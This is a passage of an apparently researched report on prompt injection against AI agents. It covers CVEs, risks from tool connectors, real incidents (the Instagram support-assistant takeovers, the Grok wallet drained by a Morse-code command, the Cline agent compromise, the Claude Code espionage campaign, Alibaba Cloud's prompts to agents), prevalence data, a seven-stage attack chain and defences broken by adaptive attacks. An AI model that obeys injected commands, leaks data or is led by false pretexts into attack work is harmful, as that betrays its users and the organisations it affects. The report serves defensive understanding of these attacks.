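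### Which flaws a better model would prevent

| Flaw | Fixed | Does the attacker have to mislead the model? |
|---|---|---|
| Copilot settings, CVE-2025-53773 | August 2025 | Yes, with a planted instruction |
| EchoLeak, CVE-2025-32711 | May 2025 | Yes, with a hidden instruction in an email |
| ChatGPT agent builder | June 2026 | Partly, since the instruction reaches the model as the user's own |
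| ServiceNow, CVE-2025-12420 | October 2025 | No, the platform mistakes the attacker for an employee |
| Langflow, CVE-2025-3248 | Version 1.3.0 | No, the server runs the attacker's code directly |
| Google Dialogflow CX | April to June 2026 | No, the attacker changes the software that runs the agents |

A model that always ignored planted instructions would have prevented EchoLeak and the attack on Copilot's settings, but would have made no difference to the flaws in Langflow or Dialogflow. In the builder case, the model had no way to detect that the employee had clicked a link instead of typing the request, but it might have refused to create an agent that follows instructions from an outside address with approvals switched off.

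Models have improved at resisting injection, so an attack like EchoLeak would probably fail more often today, but a lower success rate does not fix the underlying flaw. The Stack reports that when the GitHub researcher Michael Stepankin tested attacks on Copilot in VS Code in 2025, Claude Sonnet 4 resisted them best, but he could still trick it reliably. If Copilot cannot edit its own approval settings, an injection cannot make it change them, even when the model follows the injected instructions.

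Conversely, fixing every software flaw in the table would not stop the mail assistant from sending a contract to a convincing impostor.

### Tool connectors

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A developer who wants agents to use a calendar, for example, writes a connector, called an MCP server. When the mail assistant's harness connects to it, the connector returns a list of its tools, with each one's name, description and required input format. The harness then adds the descriptions to the model's input.

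The model reads each tool's description, which a stranger may have written. A malicious author could use a calendar tool's description to influence how the assistant uses its mail tool, and the assistant would read that description even if it never used the calendar. The assistant's owner may see only the tool's name and a short summary when she approves it. A connector written by an honest author can also contain ordinary flaws, including the kind of command injection that Trail of Bits describes.

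Approval can also become outdated, because many connectors run on their author's server, where the author can change a tool's description or code at any time. The protocol includes a message for announcing that the list of tools has changed. If the harness records only that the owner approved a tool called "calendar", she may be using a quite different tool a few months later. The lists of approved commands had the same defect, since they recorded a name but not what it stood for.

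Developers can reduce this risk by signing connectors. A digital signature lets the harness check who published a connector and whether anyone has altered it since. This protects against an outsider who tampers with the connector, but not against a dishonest author, who can sign a malicious version.

With version pinning, the harness records what the owner approved and blocks any change until she approves it. This works well for a connector that runs on her own computer, where the harness can compare every file. For a connector on someone else's server, the harness can pin the description but cannot check the code that handles her data. Pinning also delays repairs. A company that had pinned Langflow to a version before 1.3.0 would have kept the flaw that attackers were exploiting.

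Someone still has to review what the harness pins, and they need to see the full description exactly as the model receives it, because text can contain characters that people cannot see. Rehberger got Copilot to follow invisible instructions, although less reliably than visible ones. When the author releases a new version, the reviewer can concentrate on the changes. Pinning and review don't help if the agent can add connectors by itself, which was another problem Rehberger found in Copilot's project folder.

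Even a careful review of a remote connector can't show what its author does with the data. The owner would be safer giving the calendar connector only the dates and names it needs, so that a bad update couldn't expose her customers' contracts.

### What vendors count as a vulnerability

Everyone agrees that a server should not run code from strangers, but vendors and researchers disagree more often about attacks that depend on misleading the model or on permissions the vendor chose deliberately.

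*Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, by the security company Tenable, describes one such dispute. Tenable reported a prompt injection problem to GitHub in July 2025. GitHub decided that it was not a security issue, because VS Code's Workspace Trust feature asks developers whether they trust a project before enabling certain functions. On this view, a developer who trusts a malicious project has accepted the risk. But developers often open a stranger's project to find out whether it is any good, and an agent makes this more dangerous because text that used to do nothing can now influence what runs on their machine.

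An attack can reasonably be said to exploit a vulnerability if it crosses a boundary that the vendor says the product enforces. Copilot was supposed to ask before running commands, and Rehberger's attack made it stop asking, so Microsoft was right to treat that as a vulnerability. In Tenable's scenario, the victim still had to approve some of the agent's actions by mistake. GitHub's position is therefore easier to defend, although it relies on developers reading each request carefully.

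Default permissions cause similar arguments. Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42 found that an agent on Google's Vertex AI platform could obtain a credential that gave it access to data far outside its task. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* describes this as a weakness in the default permissions rather than a simple bug. Whether or not it counts as a bug, the default clearly violated the principle of least privilege. Google revised its documentation and a deployment workflow, but the documentation helps only customers who read it and change their settings.

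When Zenity presented similar attacks on several companies' agents in 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft quickly issued patches, while other providers dismissed the findings, according to TRT World's *Israeli cybersecurity firm reveals 'zero-click' hack targeting ChatGPT*.

Even a single vendor can be inconsistent about CVE numbers. The Dialogflow flaw that Varonis found did not receive one, according to The Hacker News, but two other Dialogflow flaws did. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-12952* (2025) describes one that let a developer with limited rights over an agent gain access to the wider project, and Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-48647 · Google Cloud · Dialogflow Cx* (2026) describes a missing permission check with a severity of 9.4. Google fixed them in February 2025 and March 2026. Comparing platforms by their CVE counts therefore partly measures how willing each vendor is to publish flaws.

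### Patching a flaw and removing a class

Langflow's developers correctly fixed the 2025 flaw by requiring a login for the function that checked code, but the underlying problem remained. In February 2026, a researcher reported that another part of the server also executed code from strangers. According to the researcher's article on HackerNoon, Langflow lets people publish a chatbot that anyone can use without an account. The server was supposed to run the version saved by the chatbot's owner, but it also accepted a replacement from the visitor, including any Python code in it.

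Requiring a login would have broken public chatbots, so the developers instead stopped accepting replacements from visitors. GCVE's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) lists versions before 1.9.0 as affected. Each fix closes one path to the same dangerous operation, which runs code with the server's full privileges. To remove this class of flaw, the developers would have to find every such path or run the code in a sandbox, which would limit the damage from any path they missed.

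Microsoft 365 Copilot has had further leaks since EchoLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists one from October 2025 with a severity of 9.3, and STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) lists another from March 2026 with a severity of 7.1. All of these flaws involve injected commands that disclose information, but the brief official descriptions do not establish that attackers could have used the same route each time. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that OpenAI fixed a comparable flaw in ChatGPT's Deep Research tool on 3 September 2025. That flaw could have exposed data from users' Gmail accounts.

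Some of these flaws occur because models can mistake data for instructions, a problem no vendor knows how to eliminate. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI thinks prompt injection will probably remain a threat to AI browsers such as its own ChatGPT Atlas. Vendors can still prevent particular consequences. For example, an application that never loads outside images cannot leak data through them, even if the model follows every planted command.

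Publicizing a fix can also help attackers. Langflow's developers merged their fix on 10 March 2026 and at first closed the researcher's report without publishing it. The researcher objected that without a CVE number, automatic alerts would not reach the people who use Langflow in their own products. The developers agreed and published an advisory on 16 March, and GitHub assigned the number the next day. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33017* (2026) reports that attackers were compromising Langflow systems within 20 hours of disclosure. No exploit code was public on GitHub at the time of the first attack, according to SecurityWeek, but the advisory was detailed enough for attackers to write their own.

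## Attacks on agents in use, and how often they are seen

Langflow is one of the few products described so far that real intruders, and not only researchers, have attacked. Such incidents show the harm an attack does to its victims, which a test cannot, but the evidence about them is usually poorer because nobody publishes the whole conversation and the company that investigates often has a product to defend.

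### The Instagram takeovers

On the last weekend of May 2026, intruders posted pro-Iranian images and messages on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and a senior member of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) described the method, based on a video that hackers had posted on Telegram. The attacker requested a password reset, chose to chat with Meta's AI support assistant and told it to link the victim's account to a new email address. The assistant sent a one-time code to that address, which let the attacker set a new password. The hackers also claimed to have taken short account names worth more than half a million dollars.

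The press treated this as a case of a chatbot that was easily fooled. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that AI bots are as eager to help as human support staff and as vulnerable to persuasion.

Meta gave a different explanation in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to the attorney general of Nebraska, which attributed the problem to a bug outside the assistant. Users who had lost access to their accounts could ask the support tool to email them a password reset link. Separate code should have checked that the address they gave matched the one on the account, but it did not, so the system sent reset links to addresses unconnected to the account. Meta maintains that the tool "functioned as intended".

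The two accounts differ less than they seem to. Even in the video, as Krebs on Security describes it, the attacker makes a request and the assistant carries it out without being persuaded of anything. A locked-out owner would have made much the same request, so a more suspicious model would have had little reason to doubt it. But ordinary software can easily compare two email addresses, and the result does not depend on how convincing the request is.

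That check would have stopped even an attacker who persuaded the assistant, because the link could only have gone to the real owner, provided the assistant could not add a new address to the account. Meta describes a link sent to an unconnected address, while Krebs on Security describes an assistant that first connected the new address to the account. If the assistant could do that, an attacker could have added an address and then passed the check, so Meta would also have to control who can add one. The letter does not explain which steps the model handled and which the surrounding code handled.

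A strict check can lock out people who lose their email account along with their password. They would need another way to prove who they are.

The tool misused authority it already had, since it was allowed to send reset links and sent them to the wrong people. The attackers gained new authority over the accounts, which they could now control. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) reports 20,225 people affected and dates the breach to 17 April. Meta discovered it on 31 May, the day the instructions spread on Telegram, so attackers had used the flaw for about six weeks before it became widely known. They could have read private messages and birth dates, but Meta does not know what they read.

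The Decoder's *Instagram AI chatbot breach may have affected over to 20,000 accounts* (2026) describes 20,225 affected accounts as both a minimum and an upper bound. It is an upper bound, because Meta counted accounts that had a password reset through the tool, had no second login step, and where an intruder had probably logged in, but some of those logins may have come from the owners.

Accounts with two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, were safe. Meta turned off the tool on the day it found the problem, cancelled all outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. It promised to fix the email check before restoring the tool, and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

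### The Grok-linked wallet

Bankrbot is an agent that moves cryptocurrency when a user of the social network X asks it to in a post. Its maker, Bankr, automatically creates a wallet for every X account that interacts with it, and whoever controls the X account controls the wallet. Grok, xAI's chatbot, had one of these wallets through its X account. This arrangement makes some sense for most accounts, because people decide what they post, but Grok's account posts whatever Grok writes in reply to strangers.

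CryptoSlate's *Grok's crypto wallet was just exploited by a tweet* (2026) reports that a stranger took advantage of this on 4 May 2026 by posting a message in Morse code, which Grok translated into plain English in a public reply. The translation was an order to Bankrbot to send 3 billion units of a cryptocurrency called DRB to the stranger's wallet. Bankrbot treated it as an order from the owner of Grok's wallet and made the transfer.

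Translating Morse code is an ordinary request, and Grok had no spending tool to misuse. Bankrbot had the spending authority, and it apparently checked which account had posted the order but not who had originated it. The account was Grok's, so a stricter identity check would not have blocked the order. Lupinacci and colleagues had found the same trust between agents in the laboratory.

The wallet also held a Bankr Club Membership, a digital token that widened its transfer rights on the platform. According to CryptoSlate, the membership was already in the wallet when the attacker found it, but AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556* (2026) reports that the attacker sent it there. The attack only misused existing authority if CryptoSlate's account is right. If the attacker sent the membership, a stranger could expand the authority of someone else's wallet by sending it a token, and Bankr would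 need to ask owners before a token they received changed what their wallets could do. CryptoSlate could not examine the original message, which had been deleted.

Estimates of the loss also vary. CryptoSlate gives $155,000 to $200,000. OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet*, an entry that AI software wrote from news reports, gives $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and $155,000 to $180,000 in the next. Bankr's developer, who goes by 0xDeployer, said that 80% of the funds had come back and that the DRB community would discuss the rest. Bankr could not reverse the payment, so the money came back only because the recipient returned it.

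An earlier version of Bankrbot ignored all replies from Grok, to prevent one model from passing commands to another, but Bankr's developers left this rule out when they rewrote the agent. They have now restored a stronger version, but it protects only Grok's account. Any other account that automatically repeats strangers' words would carry the same risk. Bankr also lets owners stop their wallets from acting on replies on X, but owners whose wallets Bankr created automatically may not know to do this.

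### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding assistant with more than five million installations, according to its maker. Users report problems by opening issues, which are public posts on the code-hosting site GitHub. On 21 December 2025, Cline's developers set up an agent, built on Claude, to read each new issue and respond. The agent could run commands, and anyone with a GitHub account could trigger it by opening an issue.

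According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could read the project's code on GitHub and write to issues, but it could not change the code. However, it shared a store of temporary files with the automated process that published a test version of Cline every night. An attacker who planted a command in an issue could get the agent to run a program through the command line it already had. The attacker could use that program to tamper with the shared files and take over the nightly process, gaining credentials for publishing new versions that were never available to the agent.

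The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw to Cline on 1 January 2026. In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), Khan writes that three more attempts to reach the company produced only a ticket number. Khan published the flaw on 9 February, and Cline removed the agent within half an hour.

The developers then replaced their credentials. But for npm, the public registry that distributes Cline's command-line program, they deleted the wrong credential and left the exposed one active. The next day Khan passed on a warning from an anonymous person who claimed to have working credentials. Cline replied that it had replaced them all. On 17 February, somebody used the exposed npm credential to publish a version of the program that also installed OpenClaw, the agent harness from the *Agents of Chaos* study. That version remained available for about eight hours.

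LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The number of machines may be lower, since one machine can download a program several times. The harm was low, as Cline says, because OpenClaw is a legitimate program and the rest of the release was unchanged. But users had not asked for a second agent with access to their whole system, and the intruder could have published something much worse.

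The public evidence does not establish how the intruder got the credential. Khan noticed suspicious failures in the nightly process between 31 January and 3 February, which looked like the work of a tool Khan had written and published. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026) cites GitHub records showing that an outside account had opened and closed a series of test issues by 31 January. Khan considers the issue-reading agent the most obvious way in but is not certain. Cline explains how an attacker could have used the agent and says a third party used the credential, but does not say the third party got it through the agent. In a statement quoted by the AI Incident Database, Khan denies openly testing the attack on Cline's own project and says the tests took place on a copy.

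The agent in those tests ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model in the 2026 injection competition. On Khan's copy, it still ran the planted program in every attempt, although Khan does not give the number of attempts. Coding agents install software all the time, so the command may have looked like a normal step. Attacks in the competition also had to stay hidden from the user to count, but nobody was watching Cline's agent. A model with a low average attack success rate across dozens of scenarios can still be easy to attack in a particular owner's set-up.

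Cline has said that any future automation of this kind will have read-only access and no command line. Its release processes no longer use the shared store, and it has replaced its long-lived npm credentials with a system that ties each release to a specific version of the source code. Staff must also test that old credentials no longer work, instead of relying on a list of active ones. The changes to credentials and releases would have helped however the intruder got in, so the uncertainty about the route in matters less here than in the Instagram case.

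### The espionage campaign

In these three cases, outsiders exploited an agent that someone else had set up. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a campaign in which the attackers ran the agent themselves. Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025 and attributes it to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

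Anthropic trains Claude to refuse to take part in attacks, so the attackers had to get around the developer's intentions. They posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing defences, and they divided the work into small technical tasks that each looked harmless on its own. None of this counts as escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition, because Claude did what its user's requests required.

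Claude started without access to the targets. It found weaknesses, exploited them and collected passwords and other credentials, each of which gave the attackers new authority. In some cases it also copied and sorted internal data.

Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the hands-on work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the attack. Anthropic calls this the first documented cyberattack "largely executed without human intervention" at scale. That fairly describes who did the work, but people still chose the targets, approved the break-ins and decided which data to take.

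The model's unreliability hindered the attackers. Claude sometimes reported passwords that did not work, or presented public information as a discovery, so the attackers had to check its results.

Nearly everything known about this campaign comes from Anthropic. Its report names no victims, includes none of the prompts and contains no technical traces that other organisations could compare with their own records. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since it argues in the same report that defenders need Claude to deal with such attacks. But it was probably the only party that could see both sides of the operation, and it gains no obvious benefit from admitting that spies used its product successfully.

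The pretext worked because real security testers make the same requests, and the model could not verify who employed the users. Refusing all such requests would have denied honest testers a useful tool. Anthropic's systems detected the campaign from its sustained activity rather than from any single request. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned the accounts and notified the affected organisations and the authorities. It has also improved its classifiers for detecting attacks and begun work on systems to give earlier warning. These measures cover only people who use Claude through Anthropic, which cannot see what the same group might do with another company's model.

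### Alibaba Cloud's prompts to visiting agents

Injected commands can come from service providers as well as criminals. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that a developer was using an AI agent to run routine queries through the official command-line tool of Alibaba Cloud, a Chinese provider of computing services. After about an hour, some queries began to return a long text addressed to the agent, with a request for information the queries did not need: the computer's login name and public address, the developer's email address, and the agent's model, current task, instructions and permitted tools.

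On 2 December 2026, the company confirmed that it had sent the text. It said a high rate of requests had triggered a measure against automated abuse, meant to separate suspicious traffic from normal use. It promised to stop sending such measures as prompts and to use countermeasures only when it had conclusive evidence of malicious use.

As in any indirect injection, the commands arrived in a tool's output. An agent that obeyed them would have used its access to the developer's machine to hand over data the developer had not agreed to share. No one has shown that any agent did so, and the company has not said whether it received any data. The company described the text as a response to heavy traffic, but the developer could trigger it with a single request that carried the tool's identifier. The earlier hour of use may have marked the account in some way, however. Another user of the same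 forum could not reproduce the behaviour.

Checking the supplier's identity would not have prevented this. The developer confirmed that the connection had a valid certificate for Alibaba Cloud's domain, so the text almost certainly came from the real service. Ji and colleagues' model assumes that tools come from a trusted supplier, but here the supplier itself wrote the commands. An agent has to treat a tool's output as data rather than instructions, even when it has good reason to trust the supplier.

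### Injected text on the open web

These five cases show that attacks happen, but not how common they are. Text planted on public websites is the easiest thing to count. In April 2026, Google reported on searches of Common Crawl, which archives two to three billion web pages every month. Google searched for phrases typical of prompt injections, used its model Gemini to classify each passage's purpose, and then had people check the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection quote examples of it.

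Many of the remaining injections were pranks, advice to AI systems on how to summarise a page, attempts to promote a business, or requests to leave the site alone. A small number were meant to steal data, and some were meant to make the reader's AI delete all the files on the machine. Google found little sophistication and thought the deletion commands were unlikely to work. The malicious group grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google does not say how many pages it contained.

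In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.2 billion web addresses and confirmed 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or about one page in 100,000. At that rate, an agent that read 100 random pages a day would come across an affected page about once every three years, and a million such agents would together come across nearly 1,000 a day.

Even these encounters would mostly be harmless. The count includes the same mixture of jokes, protective notices and self-promotion that Google found. Most of the injections follow a few templates, so there are far fewer authors than pages. In 5,200 trials with 13 models, Khodayari and colleagues found that models obeyed the injections at most about 8% of the time. The highest rates came from smaller models that received the page as plain text. Models obeyed less often when they also received the page's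 structure, presumably because the structure helps to show which text is out of place. About 70% of the injections were in parts of a page that a browser does not display.

The average also doesn't reflect how attackers choose their targets. A real attacker would put commands where a particular kind of agent is likely to look, as Li and colleagues did when they posted on Reddit, rather than on random pages. One issue on Cline's page would have made no difference to any of these counts.

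Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, takes a more alarming view of similar material. In March 2026 it described 12 cases and 22 techniques for hiding or phrasing commands, and concluded that attackers were already using indirect injection in real attacks. It found that the most common aim, at 28.6% of injections, was to make an AI system produce irrelevant output, while 14.2% aimed to destroy data. Unit 42 rates the data-destroying injections as critical because it ranks attacks by what the attacker wanted, whereas Google also considered whether they would work. Unit 42 doesn't give the total number of detections, so its percentages don't show how common these attacks are.

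Unit 42 also describes a scam product page containing 24 hidden prompts, all meant to make an AI ad checker approve the page. It knows of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in actual use. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against these attacks, and the article lists the products.

Counts like these also tend to capture the clumsiest attacks. Google began by searching for well-known phrases. Forcepoint, another security company, did the same for its report *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which verified ten examples on live sites. Such a search would miss a message like OpenAI's example about staff changes, which reads like ordinary office mail. Google's archive also leaves out most social media, and no public archive contains private mailboxes.

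*Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda has found phishing emails written to manipulate both the recipient and the recipient's AI assistant. These emails are close to what the mail assistant would face.

The highest published rate comes from Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), which found that detections of long malicious prompts rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. That is roughly a thousand times the rate Khodayari and colleagues found, but theirs is a share of web pages, not prompts, so the two are hard to compare. Check Point, too, sells security products, and it counts prompts that its own systems observe, which may not be typical of other companies' traffic. It also infers from a prompt's length that the command probably came from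 outside content, which is plausible but indirect. A detection shows only that a filter flagged a prompt, and the agent may not have obeyed it.

### The Promptware Kill Chain

Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *The Promptware Kill Chain*, collect attacks instead of planted text. They argue that prompt injection has developed into a kind of malware, which they call promptware, and divide an attack into seven stages:

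1. The attacker gets a command into the model's input.
2. The command overcomes the model's training or instructions to refuse.
3. The model finds out what it can reach from where it is.
4. The command survives into later sessions, for example in the agent's memory.
5. The attacker sends the agent new orders from outside.
6. The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs.
7. The agent does the damage, such as leaking data or making a payment.

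Few attacks go through every stage, and some skip the second because the model would carry out the command without it. Brodt and colleagues call the second stage "privilege escalation", although it changes which commands the model will carry out, not what it has permission to do.

Brodt and colleagues apply the scheme to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The three from 2023 had two or three stages each, while several later ones had five. The abstract lists at least 21 with four or more stages, but the introduction lists at least 15. The paper's table of cases supports the higher figure.

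This list is good evidence that attacks can now do more than they could in 2023. An attacker can store a command in an agent's memory and pass it on through the agent's mailbox, and early chatbots had neither. The list is much weaker evidence about how often attacks happen, because nearly all the cases, including EchoLeak and the Copilot settings flaw, are demonstrations by researchers. It grew from three cases in 2023 to twelve in 2024 partly because more people were looking. Brodt and colleagues also chose prominent cases, which favours elaborate ones.

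In November 2024, someone persuaded an agent called Freysa to pay out $47,000 in cryptocurrency. The agent was part of a public game whose organisers had invited people to try this, and the money was the prize. The case has nevertheless been described as the first real financial loss. The attack on Grok's wallet 18 months later was uninvited.

The scheme fits some incidents better than others. The attack that Cline's post-mortem describes needs the model only until it runs the attacker's program. After that, the attack is an ordinary computer intrusion, and a defence aimed at the model could no longer stop it. If Meta is right about the cause of the Instagram takeovers, they hardly fit the scheme, because the attackers did not need to override any instructions.

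### Surveys of companies

Surveys give much higher numbers than counts of web pages. In September 2026, IRONSCALES, which sells AI-based email security, commissioned a survey of 501 IT and security managers at US companies with 1,000 to 10,000 employees. In *AI Agents Are Getting Phished*, Hinton (2026) reports that 77% said an AI agent had acted on malicious, misleading or unauthorised content in the past year, and 57% had a confirmed case.

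Eyal Benishti, the company's chief executive, told Hinton that it would count as an incident if an agent summarised a phishing email, even if nobody acted on the summary. By that definition, the mail assistant would cause an incident almost every morning in normal use. The second most common incident, which 41% of the affected companies reported, was an attacker using an AI tool in a phishing attempt. Such an attempt need not involve the affected company's own agents.

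Some companies reported more serious incidents. About a third of the affected companies said that an AI tool had exposed sensitive information, and a similar share said that one had wrongly triggered a payment, a system change or some other process. Hinton calculates that each group makes up about a quarter of all the companies surveyed, including those that only suspected an incident. The survey had no questions about financial losses or stolen accounts.

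Other surveys give very different answers:

| Survey | What counted | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| AvePoint, June 2026 | A security breach related to an AI agent | 88.4% |
| IRONSCALES, October 2026 | An agent acted on bad content, even by summarising it | 77% |
| EMA, September 2026 | An agent acted beyond its intended scope | 65% |
| Cloud Security Alliance | A security incident involving an agent | 47% |
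| NeuralTrust, 2026 | A breach related to an AI agent | about 20% |

The highest and lowest figures in the table both concern breaches related to agents. According to Enterprise DNA (2026), AvePoint surveyed 750 IT leaders in finance, health care and government. NeuralTrust surveyed just over 160 security leaders, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *NeuralTrust Survey Finds CISOs Struggling to Secure AI Agents*. The gap of 68 percentage points is too large to be chance, so most of it must come from who was surveyed and how "breach" was understood. Both companies sell products for securing AI systems or the data they use.

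Not all of these incidents involve an attacker. The research firm EMA's figure, reported in Mascellino's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (2026), also covers agents that overstep on their own, like the one in *When Lower Privileges Suffice*. Cloud Security Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026), which Zenity commissioned, also describes agents that exceed their permissions during routine work. The Cloud Security Alliance's 47% covers security incidents of any kind. AvePoint counts manipulation by malicious or untrusted input separately, and about half of its affected organisations reported it.

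The surveys are more useful for showing how much an attacker could reach. Of the companies in the IRONSCALES survey that use agents, 49% give them access to email or messaging and 30% to finance, purchasing or payment systems. Only 19% restrict them to the public web. Of the companies that had an incident, 39% said an employee had given an AI tool access that the security team would not have approved.

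### What goes unreported

Each incident in this section became public for a specific reason. Meta had to notify state authorities because the takeovers may have exposed personal data. The payment from Grok's wallet was visible on a public blockchain, and Cline's unauthorised release in a public registry. Anthropic chose to publish its findings. One developer happened to read what Alibaba Cloud's tool had returned and posted it on a forum. An attack that leaves no public trace, exposes no personal data and affects a company that does not want to discuss it will not appear in these records.

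Insurance claims could eventually provide better figures, because an insurer records what a loss cost and must establish its cause. The insurer Resilience attributes 85% of its losses in the first half of 2026 to phishing, social engineering and transfer fraud, according to Hinton, but that figure does not separate deceived agents from deceived people. Some policies cover losses only where an employee relied in good faith on a fraudulent message. A company whose agent was deceived might therefore have no valid claim, in which case the loss would not appear in the insurer's records.

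Many victims will not know they were attacked. In the 2026 competition, participants hid thousands of successful attacks from the simulated user, and real attackers have the same reason to hide theirs. If an impostor gets a customer's contract from the mail assistant, the server's log shows an ordinary message, sent with the right credential by an agent that sends messages every day. The owner would probably find out only if the impostor later used the information in the contract.

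## Training and filters, tested by attackers who know them

The owner of the mail assistant may never notice an attack, so it would help if the assistant detected it. Developers can train the model to ignore commands from strangers, or put a second model in front of it to detect them. Many of these defences scored almost perfectly in their developers' own tests but did far worse once attackers had studied them.

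### Training on instruction levels

The ranking of system, user and tool messages goes back to *The Instruction Hierarchy* by Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024). OpenAI, which published the work, said that models often give text from strangers the same priority as the developer's instructions. The researchers found that training a model on examples of conflicting instructions worked much better than the simplest remedy, a system message that states the ranking.

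Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write the ranking as a rule. Let B be the set of responses that the higher-ranking messages allow, and C the set that satisfies the next message down. The model should choose from

B ∩ C, if that set is not empty, and otherwise from B.

If the developer has forbidden the mail assistant to send attachments to outsiders, a stranger's command to send out the contract conflicts with that ban, so the assistant should ignore the command. Without the ban, the assistant could summarise the inbox for its owner and also send the contract. Taken literally, the rule against obeying conflicting commands then allows the stranger's command, because it adds to the owner's request without contradicting it. The developer therefore also has to tell the model not to take actions requested only in a tool result.

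OpenAI kept the IH-Challenge training tasks simple, such as never revealing a PIN, so that when the model fails, it is because it obeyed the wrong message, not because the task was too hard. A short program grades each answer. During training, an attacker model writes a message that conflicts with the instruction, tries it on the current version of the model and revises it, so the attacks get harder as the model improves.

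A model could pass many of these tasks by refusing anything that mentions a password, so there are some tasks where the developer has declared the password public and a refusal counts as a failure. When the researchers left these tasks out, the model's average robustness rose from 94.1% to 95.7%, but its helpfulness score fell from 77% to 61%.

The researchers also paid 127 people to attack GPT-5 Mini before and after the training, with bounties for success. The share of tasks they broke fell from 36.2% to 11.7%, although they made more attempts on the trained model, and to 7.1% when a second model checked each answer. These people could refine their attacks, so their results are much better evidence than the trained model's 100% score on OpenAI's fixed set of injections. However, when the researchers trained a new attacker model against the finished defender, the attacker's success rate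 started low and kept climbing. The paid attackers also worked on tasks like those used in training, not on an agent with a mailbox.

*SecAlign* (2024) uses preference optimisation, which shows a model two answers to the same input and trains it to favour one. For example, the input might contain a trusted request to write code, followed by data with an unrelated question added at the end. The model is trained to favour the answer that contains the code over the one that answers the question. Developers can produce these examples by joining existing texts, without labelling them by hand. According to *May I have your Attention?* (2025), a paper about breaking such defences, SecAlign cut the success of both handwritten and computer-optimised attacks to nearly zero.

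### Separate detectors

A detector is a second model, usually much smaller than the agent's, that labels text as safe or suspicious. The harness can run it on every email before passing any to the assistant. Developers like detectors because they can add one without retraining the agent. PromptGuard, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector are classifiers of this kind, trained on both harmless text and known attacks.

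Other detectors check how the text affects a model's behavior. DataSentinel gives a model the suspicious text along with a simple task, such as repeating a secret word. If the model doesn't repeat the word, the text presumably diverted it from the task. MELON runs the agent twice, replacing the user's request with a harmless one the second time. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, something it read probably caused the call.

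### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues tested 12 published defences, ten against prompt injection and two against users seeking harmful content. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Most of the defences' developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The team adapted its attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them.

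The table gives some of the results for AgentDojo. The fixed attack is a standard one that comes with the benchmark.

| Defence | User tasks completed with no attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Marking trusted text (Spotlighting) | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Repeating the user's request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
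| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence, so a developer who tested any of these filters on that model using only that attack could have reported a perfect score for the filter.

Meta SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign for agents, is trained against known attacks. Its developers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on AgentDojo. In tests by Nasr and colleagues, the fixed attack succeeded 35% of the time against the ordinary Llama model and 5% against Meta SecAlign. Adaptive attacks succeeded 100% of the time against the ordinary model and 96% against Meta SecAlign.

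In most uses of machine learning, a model that handles 99% of its test examples will handle about 99% of similar new ones. That rate doesn't hold when an attacker picks the new examples, because he will look for ones the model fails on. Published attacks are also a poor sample of what he might try.

Attackers did better when they knew the defence, but they often succeeded without knowing it. Against MELON on a Llama model, attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the defence and 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked. Human attackers did better than the automated attack. More than 500 people entered a competition that the team ran on the same benchmark, and at least one of them found a working attack for every scenario. The automated attack succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that both it and the human attackers tried.

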